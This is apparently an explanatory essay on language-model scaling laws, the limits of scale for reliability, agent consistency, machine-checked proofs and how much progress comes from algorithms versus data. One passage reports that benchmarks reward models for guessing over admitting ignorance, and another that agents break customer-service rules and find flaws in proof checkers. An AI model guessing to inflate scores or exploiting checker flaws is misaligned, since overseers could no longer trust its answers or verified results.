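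The selection of runs is also a concern. Liu and Gore left out the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss because the theory is supposed to hold only for well-trained models. But Li and colleagues, who trained the Farseer models, had found that the data exponent falls as models grow, and a single exponent of a third is in the middle of their range. Barkeshli and colleagues found a similar spread in the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, where the data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 depending on model size.

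Mlodozeniec and Frei's finding that very different constants can fit the same published runs applies to this theory too. Fitting the theory to the Chinchilla runs with width and depth separate puts the best ratio at 36 tokens per parameter, while the coefficients of the simpler formula imply about 24.

The theory does explain why Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the shape of a network made little difference. For the Chinchilla models, the best width is about 64 times the number of layers, but any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5 percent.

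### Steps or data

Liu and Gore also suggest, based on the time law, that the number of training steps limits pretraining more than the supply of text does, provided the text is already plentiful and varied enough. In their account, loss falls slowly because the gradients shrink, and more text helps mainly because each new batch allows another step. If so, companies might keep lowering the loss by going through the same text again.

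This matters to anyone worried about running out of text, but the evidence is indirect. All three families of models trained on fresh text at every step, so the number of steps and the amount of text rose together, and the fits can't separate their effects. When Chen and colleagues trained models on repeated text, the larger ones began to memorise it. Liu and Gore would presumably consider that text, at only 100 million tokens, too small, but the theory doesn't give a minimum size.

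Changing the batch size is another test. If engineers raise the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, as is common, cutting the batch size to a quarter doubles the training time on the same text. The time penalty should then fall by about a fifth, at least until the batches are so small that noise dominates.

### Width again, with real word frequencies

In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) study width in a model simple enough to solve. It predicts the next word from the current one alone and represents each word by a fixed list of random numbers. They ask how much accuracy the model loses because the list is short.

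How fast the avoidable error falls as the model widens depends on how unequal the word frequencies are. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to its frequency rank raised to the power −α, with α close to 1. If α is above 1, the avoidable error falls as a power of the width, with exponent α − 1. If α is exactly 1, it falls only with the logarithm of the width. In that case, with a vocabulary of 50,257 words, a width of about 220 would remove half of the avoidable error and a width of about 3,400 would remove three quarters. If α is below 1, widening the model hardly helps until the width is a sizeable fraction of the vocabulary.

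Enoch and Dohmatob measured α at 0.935 for WikiText-2 and 0.944 for a large collection of web text, which puts real text in the range where their theory gives no power law in the width. Their curves closely match the measured error of their simple model on both texts, so the mathematics seems sound, but it explains that model better than it explains language-model scaling.

It also conflicts with the idea that loss falls as 1/width whatever the text, because in this model that would need an α of 2, and word frequencies are nowhere near so unequal. This shows that crowding many words into few dimensions doesn't produce a 1/width law by itself. It doesn't refute the idea, because real models learn their representations and look at much more than one word, and because Enoch and Dohmatob measure error by squared differences instead of the usual loss.

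### What would settle it

| Account | Size exponent | Data exponent | Effect of changing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization model | a | a/(a + 1), always smaller | changes both |
| Data manifold | 4/d | depends on d | changes both |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | no prediction | γ/(2β), so far 0.14 and 0.19 | changes the data exponent by a calculable amount |
| Liu and Gore | 1/3 at the best shape | 1/3 | changes only the coefficients |

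Liu and Gore suggest that the last two may each be right at a different stage of training. Early on, a model's probabilities are spread out and the exponent depends on the text. Later they become peaked and the one-third law applies. But Cagnetta and colleagues let most networks go through the text between 8 and 20 times, rather than stopping early, and kept the settings that gave the lowest loss on unseen text. They studied what a model can learn from a limited text, while Liu and Gore studied how fast it learns from an unlimited one, so their answers could differ even for the same model.

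Ardalani and colleagues found that filtering the text changes both exponents, which seems to be evidence against fixed exponents. But their fits also gave implausibly low floors, and a floor that is too low makes the exponents too small. Barkeshli and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Liu and Gore's 1/width law. In a two-layer network with a large vocabulary, most of the parameters are in the table that turns tokens into numbers, and that table grows in proportion to width. A 1/width law should then give a size exponent between about 0.7 and 1. The exponent was 0.98 with bigram text, but 0.5 or lower with real text. Liu and Gore can answer that their laws hold only for large models, and a two-layer network is very small.

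A cleaner experiment would use artificial text. Researchers can generate sequences in which uncertainty and correlation fade at rates they choose. For some kinds of artificial text, they can also calculate the irreducible loss exactly, which removes the largest source of error in fitted exponents. They could train the same well-tuned transformers on two such texts, one with γ/(2β) equal to 0.15 and the other with 0.45. If Cagnetta and colleagues' account holds generally, the exponent of the second curve should be three times that of the first. If Liu and Gore are right about well-trained models, the two exponents should be the same.

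To separate the effect of steps from that of data, the team could then compare one pass through a fixed amount of text with three. On the first account, repetition can't reveal a connection too faint to distinguish from chance in that text. On the second, the extra steps should lower the loss almost as much as new text would. Nobody has published either comparison at a scale that would settle the question.

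### "Learning mechanics" and its critics

Simon and colleagues think that work of this kind is starting to form a theory, which they call "learning mechanics" by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion. They want it to make numerical predictions about training from the basic equations. Michaud, one of the 14 authors, came up with one of the best-known explanations of the power law, but he and his co-authors say its cause is still unknown.

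Simon and colleagues are optimistic mainly because researchers know the equations that govern a neural network's training and can record every parameter at every step, which no biologist can do with a brain. Networks are hard to understand because so many parts interact. Physicists face the same problem with gases, and solve it by describing averages over huge numbers of molecules. Simon and colleagues hope to do the same for networks, and they compare scaling laws to Kepler's and Boyle's laws, which were discovered before they were explained.

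Theorists have largely explained one regularity in training. A network in training can be seen as a point on a landscape whose height is the loss. If each step uses all the training data and the learning rate is η, the steepest curvature around the network rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. In a valley with curvature s, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. If s is greater than 2/η, that factor is below −1, so the network jumps across the valley and lands further from the bottom than it started. Theorists have since found that this jumping pushes the network towards flatter ground, which keeps it from diverging.

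Simon and colleagues also describe the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that a real network roughly approximates an infinitely large one, so finite size saves money but usually makes the model worse. Liu and Gore's penalties for width and depth are consistent with this. The hypothesis would be false if someone found a benefit of finite size that engineers could get in no other way.

*Quick Paper Review*, an online response to the paper, finds the paper's case that some theory will exist stronger than its case that the theory will be useful or broad, but is convinced by neither. Its writer complains that learning mechanics has mostly produced more learning mechanics, which explains things people already knew, and reports hearing from engineers that academic theories of this kind haven't helped them with large language models. The review adds that the programme doesn't try to find out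 what a particular network has learned, so it wouldn't let anyone audit a model, and that even a successful version would cover only part of deep learning.

The first complaint is largely fair as a criticism of the explanations of scaling. Except for Cagnetta and colleagues' two datasets, nearly all the exponents came before the theories. Simon and colleagues reply to such criticism that the field is young and small compared with other sciences, and that theories of parts of the system can be useful without a theory of the whole.

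A commenter on the review argued that if sophisticated theories of learning still explain so little about the best models, perhaps the complexity lies in the data and theorists should study that instead. The reviewer was not persuaded, and asked why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists in either place. The reviewer also thought that simple models of superposition had been more productive than the rest of the theory, because at least one leading company uses methods derived from them. Liu and Gore also derive their width law from superposition. The reviewer has since become slightly more optimistic about part of the field.

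### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Both sides agree on one practical success, which concerns hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate. A poor choice can ruin a run. A company can try hundreds of values on a small model but not on one that costs $100 million, so it would like to find the best learning rate on the small model and reuse it on the large one. This fails under the usual way of setting up a network, because the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider.

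Common optimisers change each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. A unit in the middle of the network adds up signals from all the units in the layer below. If that layer has 1,000 units and each connection shifts a little in the helpful direction, the total shifts about 1,000 times as far as it would from one connection. With 10,000 units, the same learning rate shifts the total ten times as far again, and training may become unstable.

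Greg Yang and Edward Hu asked how each layer's learning rate and starting values should change with width so that training still works in an infinitely wide network. They found that every choice that keeps training stable and lets the network learn leads to one of two outcomes. In one, the network fits the data but its internal representations hardly change, so it never learns new features. In the other, the representations keep developing. The rules that lead to the second outcome are called the maximal update parameterization, or µP. Among other things, they make the learning rate for the middle layers inversely proportional to width with a common type of optimiser.

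Under these rules the best learning rate stays nearly constant as the network widens. In 2022 Yang and colleagues chose settings on a model with 40 million parameters and used them to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than the published GPT-3 model of that size, and the search for settings used about 7 percent as much compute as the training run. Rahimi had asked in 2017 for this kind of rule, one that has a reason behind it and that newcomers can learn.

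*Quick Paper Review* counts it as the notable exception but notes that engineers could have found such rules by experiment or derived them from a much simpler model. The theory also doesn't fully explain why the rules work so well. It describes networks of infinite width, while Simon and colleagues note that the width of real networks is far smaller than the size of their datasets. Settings carry over only if they stop changing at modest widths, and researchers are still working out why they stop changing so early.

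The rules may also affect the scaling curves. In Barkeshli and colleagues' small networks, the size exponent on real text was about 0.35 with the usual set-up and about 0.5 with µP, which would mean the best model size grows more slowly with compute than Hoffmann and colleagues found. The team calls this result preliminary, and the two sets of runs also differed in batch size and in how much text the model could see at once. If the difference holds in larger models, it will be evidence that the exponents aren't fixed, because engineers would have changed the slope just by scaling their settings differently.

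## Can scale make models reliable?

Nobody knows for certain why the exponents are so small, but the compute they imply is easy to calculate. Coveney and Succi, who both work on computer simulation, did this in *The wall confronting large language models* (2025) and concluded that no reasonable amount of compute will make these models reliable enough for science. Their argument is a quantitative version of Marcus's charge that greater scale does not bring reliability.

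### What small exponents cost

People who run simulations know how fast their errors should shrink. For example, a computer can estimate the slope of the curve y = x⁴ at x = 1, which is exactly 4, by subtracting the curve's height at 1 − h from its height at 1 + h and dividing by 2h. With h = 0.1 it gets 4.04, and with h = 0.01 it gets 4.0004, so a spacing ten times finer makes the error a hundred times smaller. Eventually rounding errors outweigh this gain, and a finer spacing makes the answer worse. Coveney and Succi write that, strictly speaking, a "wall" is a reversal of this kind, and that language models have not hit one.

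Coveney and Succi worry that language models improve too slowly. When a problem has too many variables for a fine grid, scientists use Monte Carlo methods, which average over random samples. The error falls as compute^−0.5, so a tenfold cut takes 100 times the compute, which scientists already find hard to accept. For language models, Coveney and Succi use the exponents that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020. Even if they generously round these up to 0.1, a tenfold cut in error takes ten billion times the resources. With the exponent for compute, 0.05, it takes 10²⁰ times the compute.

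Coveney and Succi suggest two reasons for such small exponents. Neural networks turn well-behaved inputs into outputs in which extreme values are common, and averaging over such data takes far more samples. Large datasets also contain huge numbers of patterns that arise by chance. Both ideas are plausible, but they do not derive an exponent from either.

| What has to shrink | Exponent for compute | Compute to halve it | Compute to cut it tenfold |
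|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo error | 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| Reducible loss, Liu and Gore's law | 1/6 | 64 times | a million times |
| Reducible loss, lowest exponent in the recent fits | 0.10 | about 1,000 times | ten billion times |
| Total loss, Kaplan and colleagues | 0.05 | about a million times | 10²⁰ times |

The bottom row gives the scale-up needed for a reduction no model can achieve, since halving a total loss of 2.50 would take it well below the floor in the refitted Chinchilla data. Coveney and Succi write that DeepMind's later work conveys essentially the same message as the 2020 study. That work does show diminishing returns, but once the fit includes a floor, the scale-up needed for a tenfold cut in the part of the loss that can shrink drops from 10²⁰ to between 10⁶ and 10¹⁰.

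But a fair comparison with Monte Carlo makes language models look worse than the table does. When the loss is close to its floor, the reducible loss is roughly proportional to the square of the errors in the model's probabilities. Making those errors ten times smaller therefore requires a hundredfold cut in the reducible loss, which takes 10¹² times the compute under the one-sixth law. Coveney and Succi are right that language models converge very slowly by the standards of their field.

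### Why loss is not a rate of mistakes

Coveney and Succi call the loss a "pseudo-metric" because it does not measure error the way a simulation does. They then treat it as an error anyway, which is the weakest step in their argument.

Part of the loss comes from the unpredictability of text rather than from mistakes. Where there is a right answer, reliability usually depends on whether the model prefers it to the alternatives. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model always picks the likelier one. If training raises the probability of the right answer from 0.49 to 0.51, the loss on that token falls by only 0.04, but the model goes from always wrong to always right. Raising the probability further to 0.99 reduces the loss by another 0.66, but the model's answer stays the same.

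Long tasks magnify small gains in per-step accuracy, as all-or-nothing scoring does. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes a 100-step task without a mistake in 37 percent of its attempts. At 99.9 percent per step, it does so in 90 percent. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes will succeed more often than this.

So a model trained with 64 times the compute could make far more or far fewer than half as many mistakes. A version of the argument still holds, because in the law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to test scores, the share of wrong answers also falls as a power of compute once a model gets nearly everything right. With an exponent of 0.2, the value in the earlier invented example, removing nine tenths of the remaining mistakes would take 100,000 times the compute. That holds only while the training recipe stays the same, and companies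 change it all the time.

### Why models guess

Some mistakes would remain even with unlimited compute. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) what a model must get wrong after pretraining, even if everything in its training text is true. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

They connect writing a true statement to the easier job of recognising one. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them falsehoods chosen at random. Sort the pile with the language model itself, by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible falsehoods. Every falsehood that passes this test has a probability of more than 1/|E| of coming out when the model writes. But each falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile. The model's error rate in writing must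 therefore be at least about twice its error rate in sorting:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

|V| is the number of valid statements, and the second term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It compares the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold with the share of real text found there. Pretraining drives δ towards zero, because if the two differed, rescaling the probabilities would lower the loss.

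A model can't sort true statements from false ones when the facts follow no pattern and the training text doesn't contain them. For example, you can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts are missing with a method of Alan Turing's. It uses the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate the share that doesn't appear at all. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The theorem subtracts corrections, which are large for small samples. With 100 million training facts, they lower the bound to about 18 percent.

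The bound applies to any method of learning from that text, so a larger model can't avoid it. More text helps if it repeats facts that the old text stated once, but new text also introduces people whose birthdays appear nowhere else. Better models can fix other mistakes. When asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek's V3 model answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, while its reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and reliably answered "1".

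Kalai and colleagues do not think hallucination is inevitable. A program that used a list of known answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never make anything up. But it would predict ordinary text badly, and so have a large δ. Pretraining rewards predicting such text well, so a company has to teach the model to admit ignorance in later training.

The usual tests discourage models from saying "I don't know." If a right answer scores one point and everything else scores zero, a model with a 5 percent chance of being right should guess. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives only partial credit. The nine include all six tests for which Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score possible with a given amount of compute, so a model can raise its scores on those six by guessing more often.

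They propose announcing a confidence threshold t, then giving one point for a correct answer and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80 percent sure expects to lose a point by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), and one that is 95 percent sure expects to gain half a point. They want this rule in the main tests that companies compete on, since a separate hallucination test would have too little influence. The rule takes almost no compute, though it only works if the model's confidence is accurate.

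### Half the time, or four times in five

Mistakes on longer jobs are easier to study, because someone can check whether the job got done. The research organisation METR estimates how long a human expert takes to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits an S-shaped curve to each AI agent's chance of success against that time. The agent's 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and its 80 percent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80 percent.

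An online analysis, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, estimates that the 50 percent horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year after METR revised its tasks in January 2026, up from roughly threefold before 2024. Another essay, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its writer warns against taking the number literally, because the task set has few very long tasks and the human times for those are often guesses. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the revised set as nearly saturated.

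The 80 percent horizon is much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.5, under the older set of tasks, METR first estimated 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and only 27 minutes at 80 percent. Extending the same curve to 95 percent would give a horizon of about two minutes. That figure is too pessimistic, since the formula assumes the curve is equally steep throughout, and a few badly specified tasks are enough to cause failures at any length. But the relevant horizon depends heavily on the success rate a person needs. The 50 percent horizon is useful to someone who can throw away a bad attempt, but a bank that lets an agent move money needs a higher success rate, for which METR doesn't estimate a horizon.

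An agent with an 80 percent success rate may solve the same four tasks in five every time, or it may have a four in five chance of solving any given task. The first agent is much easier to use, because people can learn which tasks not to give it. The second will succeed at a task five times in a row only about a third of the time.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks (GAIA) and 26 airline customer-service tasks (τ-bench). Each agent tried every task five times under identical conditions. An agent's consistency score is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its attempts at a task that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0.36 if it succeeds four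 times in five on every task.

Consistency stayed low and improved little over the two years, while accuracy rose a great deal. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning still caused failures in many models. But the latest models broke the airline's rules much less often, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Newer models also estimated their own chances of success more accurately, but on GAIA they got no better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest got worse.

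The consistency score gives an agent that never solves a task a perfect score on it, which weakens the comparison between models. If a better model solves that task half the time, its score drops to 0, although it has lost no ability. Some of the lack of progress in consistency may therefore come from models starting to solve tasks they used to fail every time. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score to be separate from ability, and they acknowledge other limits, such as using only two tests and one software set-up for each. Their finding still matters to anyone deciding whether to let an agent work alone. They point out that coding assistants spread despite their unreliability because a person reviews the code. For comparison, American aviation rules aim for at most one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

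### Checking the work from outside

All of this concerns a model whose answers people must accept or reject as given. Near the end of their paper, Coveney and Succi mention a different arrangement, in which the model generates proposals and other components evaluate them. They suggest letting language models "do what generative models are meant to do: hallucinate" and using the results as material for a search.

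A company can use more compute to make a model reliable when a program can check its answers. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of ten, and a program can tell a correct proof from a wrong one. After 22 independent attempts, the chance that all have failed is about 10 percent. After 44 it is 1 percent, and after 66 it is 0.1 percent. Each tenfold cut in the risk of failure takes another 22 attempts, whereas cutting a model's loss tenfold multiplies the compute by a million or more. If every attempt fails, the user gets no answer instead of a wrong one. Real attempts are not independent, however, and more of them won't help with a problem the model can't solve at all.

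In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tested models without such a program, on ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, models including GPT-5.2 Pro produced confident proofs of all ten, but experts judged only two correct.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45 percent came with code in Lean, a programming language for proofs, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena Project blog. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against the rules of logic. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on,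 according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

Those withdrawals are weak evidence on their own, because a single mistake caused all three and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code anyway. The better argument is that mathematicians can rely on a checked theorem without knowing how often its author fails, but someone has to read each unchecked one. The model failed on thousands of other problems, by OpenAI's own account in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

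A machine check can also work on a proof too long for people to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and had "full confidence" in the result.

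### What a check covers

A proof checker verifies only the statement written in code, which may not be the intended theorem. Xena Project gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right to a casual reader but is false, because the whole numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

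A written proof can also differ from the computer-checked one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with the Lean code published beside it. One lemma in the paper states a stronger estimate than the code proves. The error is unlikely to be fatal. Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led the comparison, thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. But a reader can't use the code as evidence for the paper's argument.

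The checker may have bugs too. In August 2026 Lean's developers published reports on flaws in its kernel, and AI agents are good at finding such flaws. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the response. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and users can run a proof through all of them, so a mistake would have to get past several separately written programs. Claude wrote one of the four under close human supervision, along with a proof that the kernel's rules are consistent.

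Outside mathematics, the checks vary a great deal in strength.

| Task | Possible check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | a proof checker such as Lean | a formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Writing a program with an exact specification | a proof covering every input | needs that nobody put in the specification |
| Writing an ordinary program | running tests | cases that nobody tested |
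| Refunding an airline ticket | comparing the amount with the booking and the fare rules | whether the customer deserved an exception |
| Stating someone's birthday | looking it up in a register | mistakes in the register |
| Giving legal advice or a diagnosis | an expert's opinion, or what happens later | whatever the expert overlooks, or harm already done |

Software is moving up this table. Proving a program correct used to cost ten times as much as writing it, de Moura says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, so companies did it only for critical code such as cryptography. Chip designers use the same methods, and French researchers have used them to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits, according to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Early in 2026, a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely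 used compression library, in Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input, according to de Moura's *Lean* (2026). Compression suits this because its main requirement, that unpacking a compressed file gives back the original, is easy to state.

People can't write down such a requirement for a fair divorce settlement or a good summary of a meeting. For work like that, they have to rely on a model that flags its uncertain answers or on a person who reads everything it produces. Extra compute makes it harder for a person to read everything, because the model can write more while the reader has no more time.

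## How much of the progress is scale and how much is human design?

Even a machine-checked proof depends on a person to state the right theorem. In *A Better Lesson*, his 2019 reply to Sutton, Brooks argues similarly that when an AI method seems to work without human ingenuity, people have only moved the ingenuity somewhere else. Language models are a good test of this because researchers have tried to measure how much of the models' progress came from scale and how much from better designs and better training text.

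### Where the ingenuity goes

Brooks starts with convolution, which builds in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. He then describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph sign. No person would do that, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. But the colour a camera records depends on the light as well as the sign, and the network had not learned to correct for this. Engineers could program the correction, or they could collect and label enough pictures for the network to learn it. Brooks thinks that labelling the pictures builds in knowledge just as much as programming the correction, and calls it "sleight of hand" to claim otherwise.

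He also objects to how much data, money and energy neural networks use. People often learn from a handful of examples where a network needs millions, and only very large companies can afford the biggest training runs. The computers in a self-driving car use about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Brooks concludes that we should count all the resources a solution requires, including human effort. That is sensible advice for anyone with a budget, but it doesn't contradict Sutton's claim, which is about which methods end up performing best.

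### Designing a learner and describing a domain

Sutton's defenders reply that designing a general learner is different from writing down facts about a subject. Telling a chess program to protect its king builds in knowledge of chess, but designing a network in which any part of the input can influence any other doesn't build in knowledge of any particular subject. On this view, most of the human work on network design is what Sutton recommends.

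It is hard to decide which methods count as general. Convolution seems to encode knowledge about pictures, but it also works on sound and Go boards. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, and others now use it for images and proteins. If people call a design general because it won, then the Bitter Lesson's claim that general methods win is true by definition.

Before comparing a component's performance with alternatives, one way to judge whether it depends on knowledge of one domain is to ask whether it works unchanged in fields its designers were not considering. A second question is whether its advantage grows or shrinks as compute increases. Neither question is enough alone. It is just arithmetic that methods that scale better win at large scale. Sutton makes the substantive claim that designs that depend on knowledge of one domain will usually scale worse, which could turn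 out to be false.

### How fast the methods improve

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how much less compute a language model needs each year to reach the same loss. They gathered published results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on Wikipedia articles or newspaper text. They then fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with one change:

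$$L = \frac{A}{\left(N e^{g_N t}\right)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(D e^{g_D t}\right)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the publication date in years. The formula treats a newer model as if it had more parameters and more text than it does, and the growth rates g_N and g_D set how much more. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the yearly gain in efficiency is the sum of the two rates. The team left out the irreducible loss because they could not estimate it reliably from their data, and reported that including it hardly changed the result.

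"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. Over nine years, that uncertainty compounds. Halving every 14 months makes training about 200 times more efficient, while halving every 5 months makes it about three million times more efficient. The paper's central estimate is a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023. Companies increased the actual compute about a million times over the same period, so scale contributed more. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, the paper attributes an estimated 81 percent of the improvement to bigger models and more text, and 19 percent to better methods.

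The 22,000-fold gain is an extrapolation, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with anything like modern compute. Methods also improved as budgets grew, which makes their effects hard to separate, and the fit cannot separate better algorithms from better text. Parker Whitfill also objected that the formula treats all laboratories as equally skilled at any given date. Correcting this could make progress as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose writer worked on the 2024 study, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The writer guesses that the gain is about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, but this estimate also covers training after pretraining.

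### Gains that need scale

The larger estimates are hard to reconcile with how little the designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the newer model's training nearly a million times more efficient. Yet both are transformers, and most of the differences between them look like refinements.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing gains by training small models, changing one component at a time, and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes since 2012 each saved less than half the compute. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, made training 7.9 times more efficient, less than the 21.7 times that multiplying their separate gains would give. Adding published estimates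 for better text, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts networks, which use only part of their parameters for each token, brings the total to about 76 times, far short of 22,000.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high loss and about a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. This happens whenever a new design has a larger exponent. Suppose the old design's reducible loss is bC^(−k₁) and the new one's is aC^(−k₂). If the new design can match the old one with f times less compute, then

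$$a\left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{-k_2} = b\,C^{-k_1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/k_2} C^{\,1-k_1/k_2}$$

If the exponents were 0.08 for the old design and 0.10 for the new one, the new design's advantage, f, would grow as C^0.2. Ten thousand times the compute would then make that advantage 6.3 times larger, even with no change to either design.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to about 10²² operations, a typical large budget for 2023. At that budget, switching to transformers would be equivalent to having 352 times the compute, and following Hoffmann's advice on model size instead of Kaplan's would give another factor of 3.7. All other changes would give a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to roughly 3,400, and the first two changes account for 88 percent of that on a logarithmic scale. The refinements to the transformer since 2017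 gave about the same saving at every size the team tried.

This depends on a very long extrapolation. The study's largest transformers had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that it infers gains at up to 10²³ operations from runs of at most 10¹⁸. The LSTMs may also be badly tuned, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and they found that the two big changes still account for most of the gain when the gap between the exponents is 25 percent larger or smaller.

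There may be no single answer to what share of progress came from scale, because people invented the transformer but compute made it valuable. The apparent speed of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63 percent in efficiency a year when measured against an LSTM, but only a single twofold gain and no further improvement when measured against an ordinary transformer.

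*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large scale because they expected budgets to grow, and they might have found different methods if budgets had been fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect matters less over short periods. In his invented example, a company's gain from this year's methods over last year's is about 3.3 times at the new, larger budget and 2.5 times at the old one, so most of the gain would have come without more compute.

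### Better text

Some of what these studies call algorithmic progress may be better training text. Millidge makes this case in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, which objects to calling all progress not explained by compute "algorithmic". Dwarkesh Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests because comparing losses isn't fair when the training text differs.

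With 10¹⁹ operations, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text had the same effect as using 12 times the compute. Replacing the GPT-2 recipe with the 2025 one was equivalent to 3.7 times the compute. Changing both was equivalent to about 15 times the compute, or 1.57 times a year, well short of the 44 times that multiplying the two gains would give. This shortfall is in tension with the study's conclusion that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact.

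| Study | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | published models, 2012 to 2023 | about 2.8 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | small experiments, extended to 2023 budgets | about 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | small experiments, 2019 to 2025 | about 1.6 times |

Patel and Han, whose largest runs used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Much of that work keeps very large runs from breaking down, which has no value at small scale. Big models may also cope better with bad text because they have capacity to spare. The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that mixes web pages with scientific papers, code and patents, did worse than those trained on the older web text, probably because multiple-choice questions in English don't reward knowledge of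 code. So 12 to 3.7 is a reasonable estimate for small models on easy tests, but nobody has published the same comparison at the scale of a commercial model.

### Small new models and large old ones

Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, uses improvements of this kind to argue that scale is becoming less important. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she points out that Llama-3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of the parameters. On a public leaderboard, more and more models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. She attributes this to cleaner text, better training after pretraining, and better optimisation.

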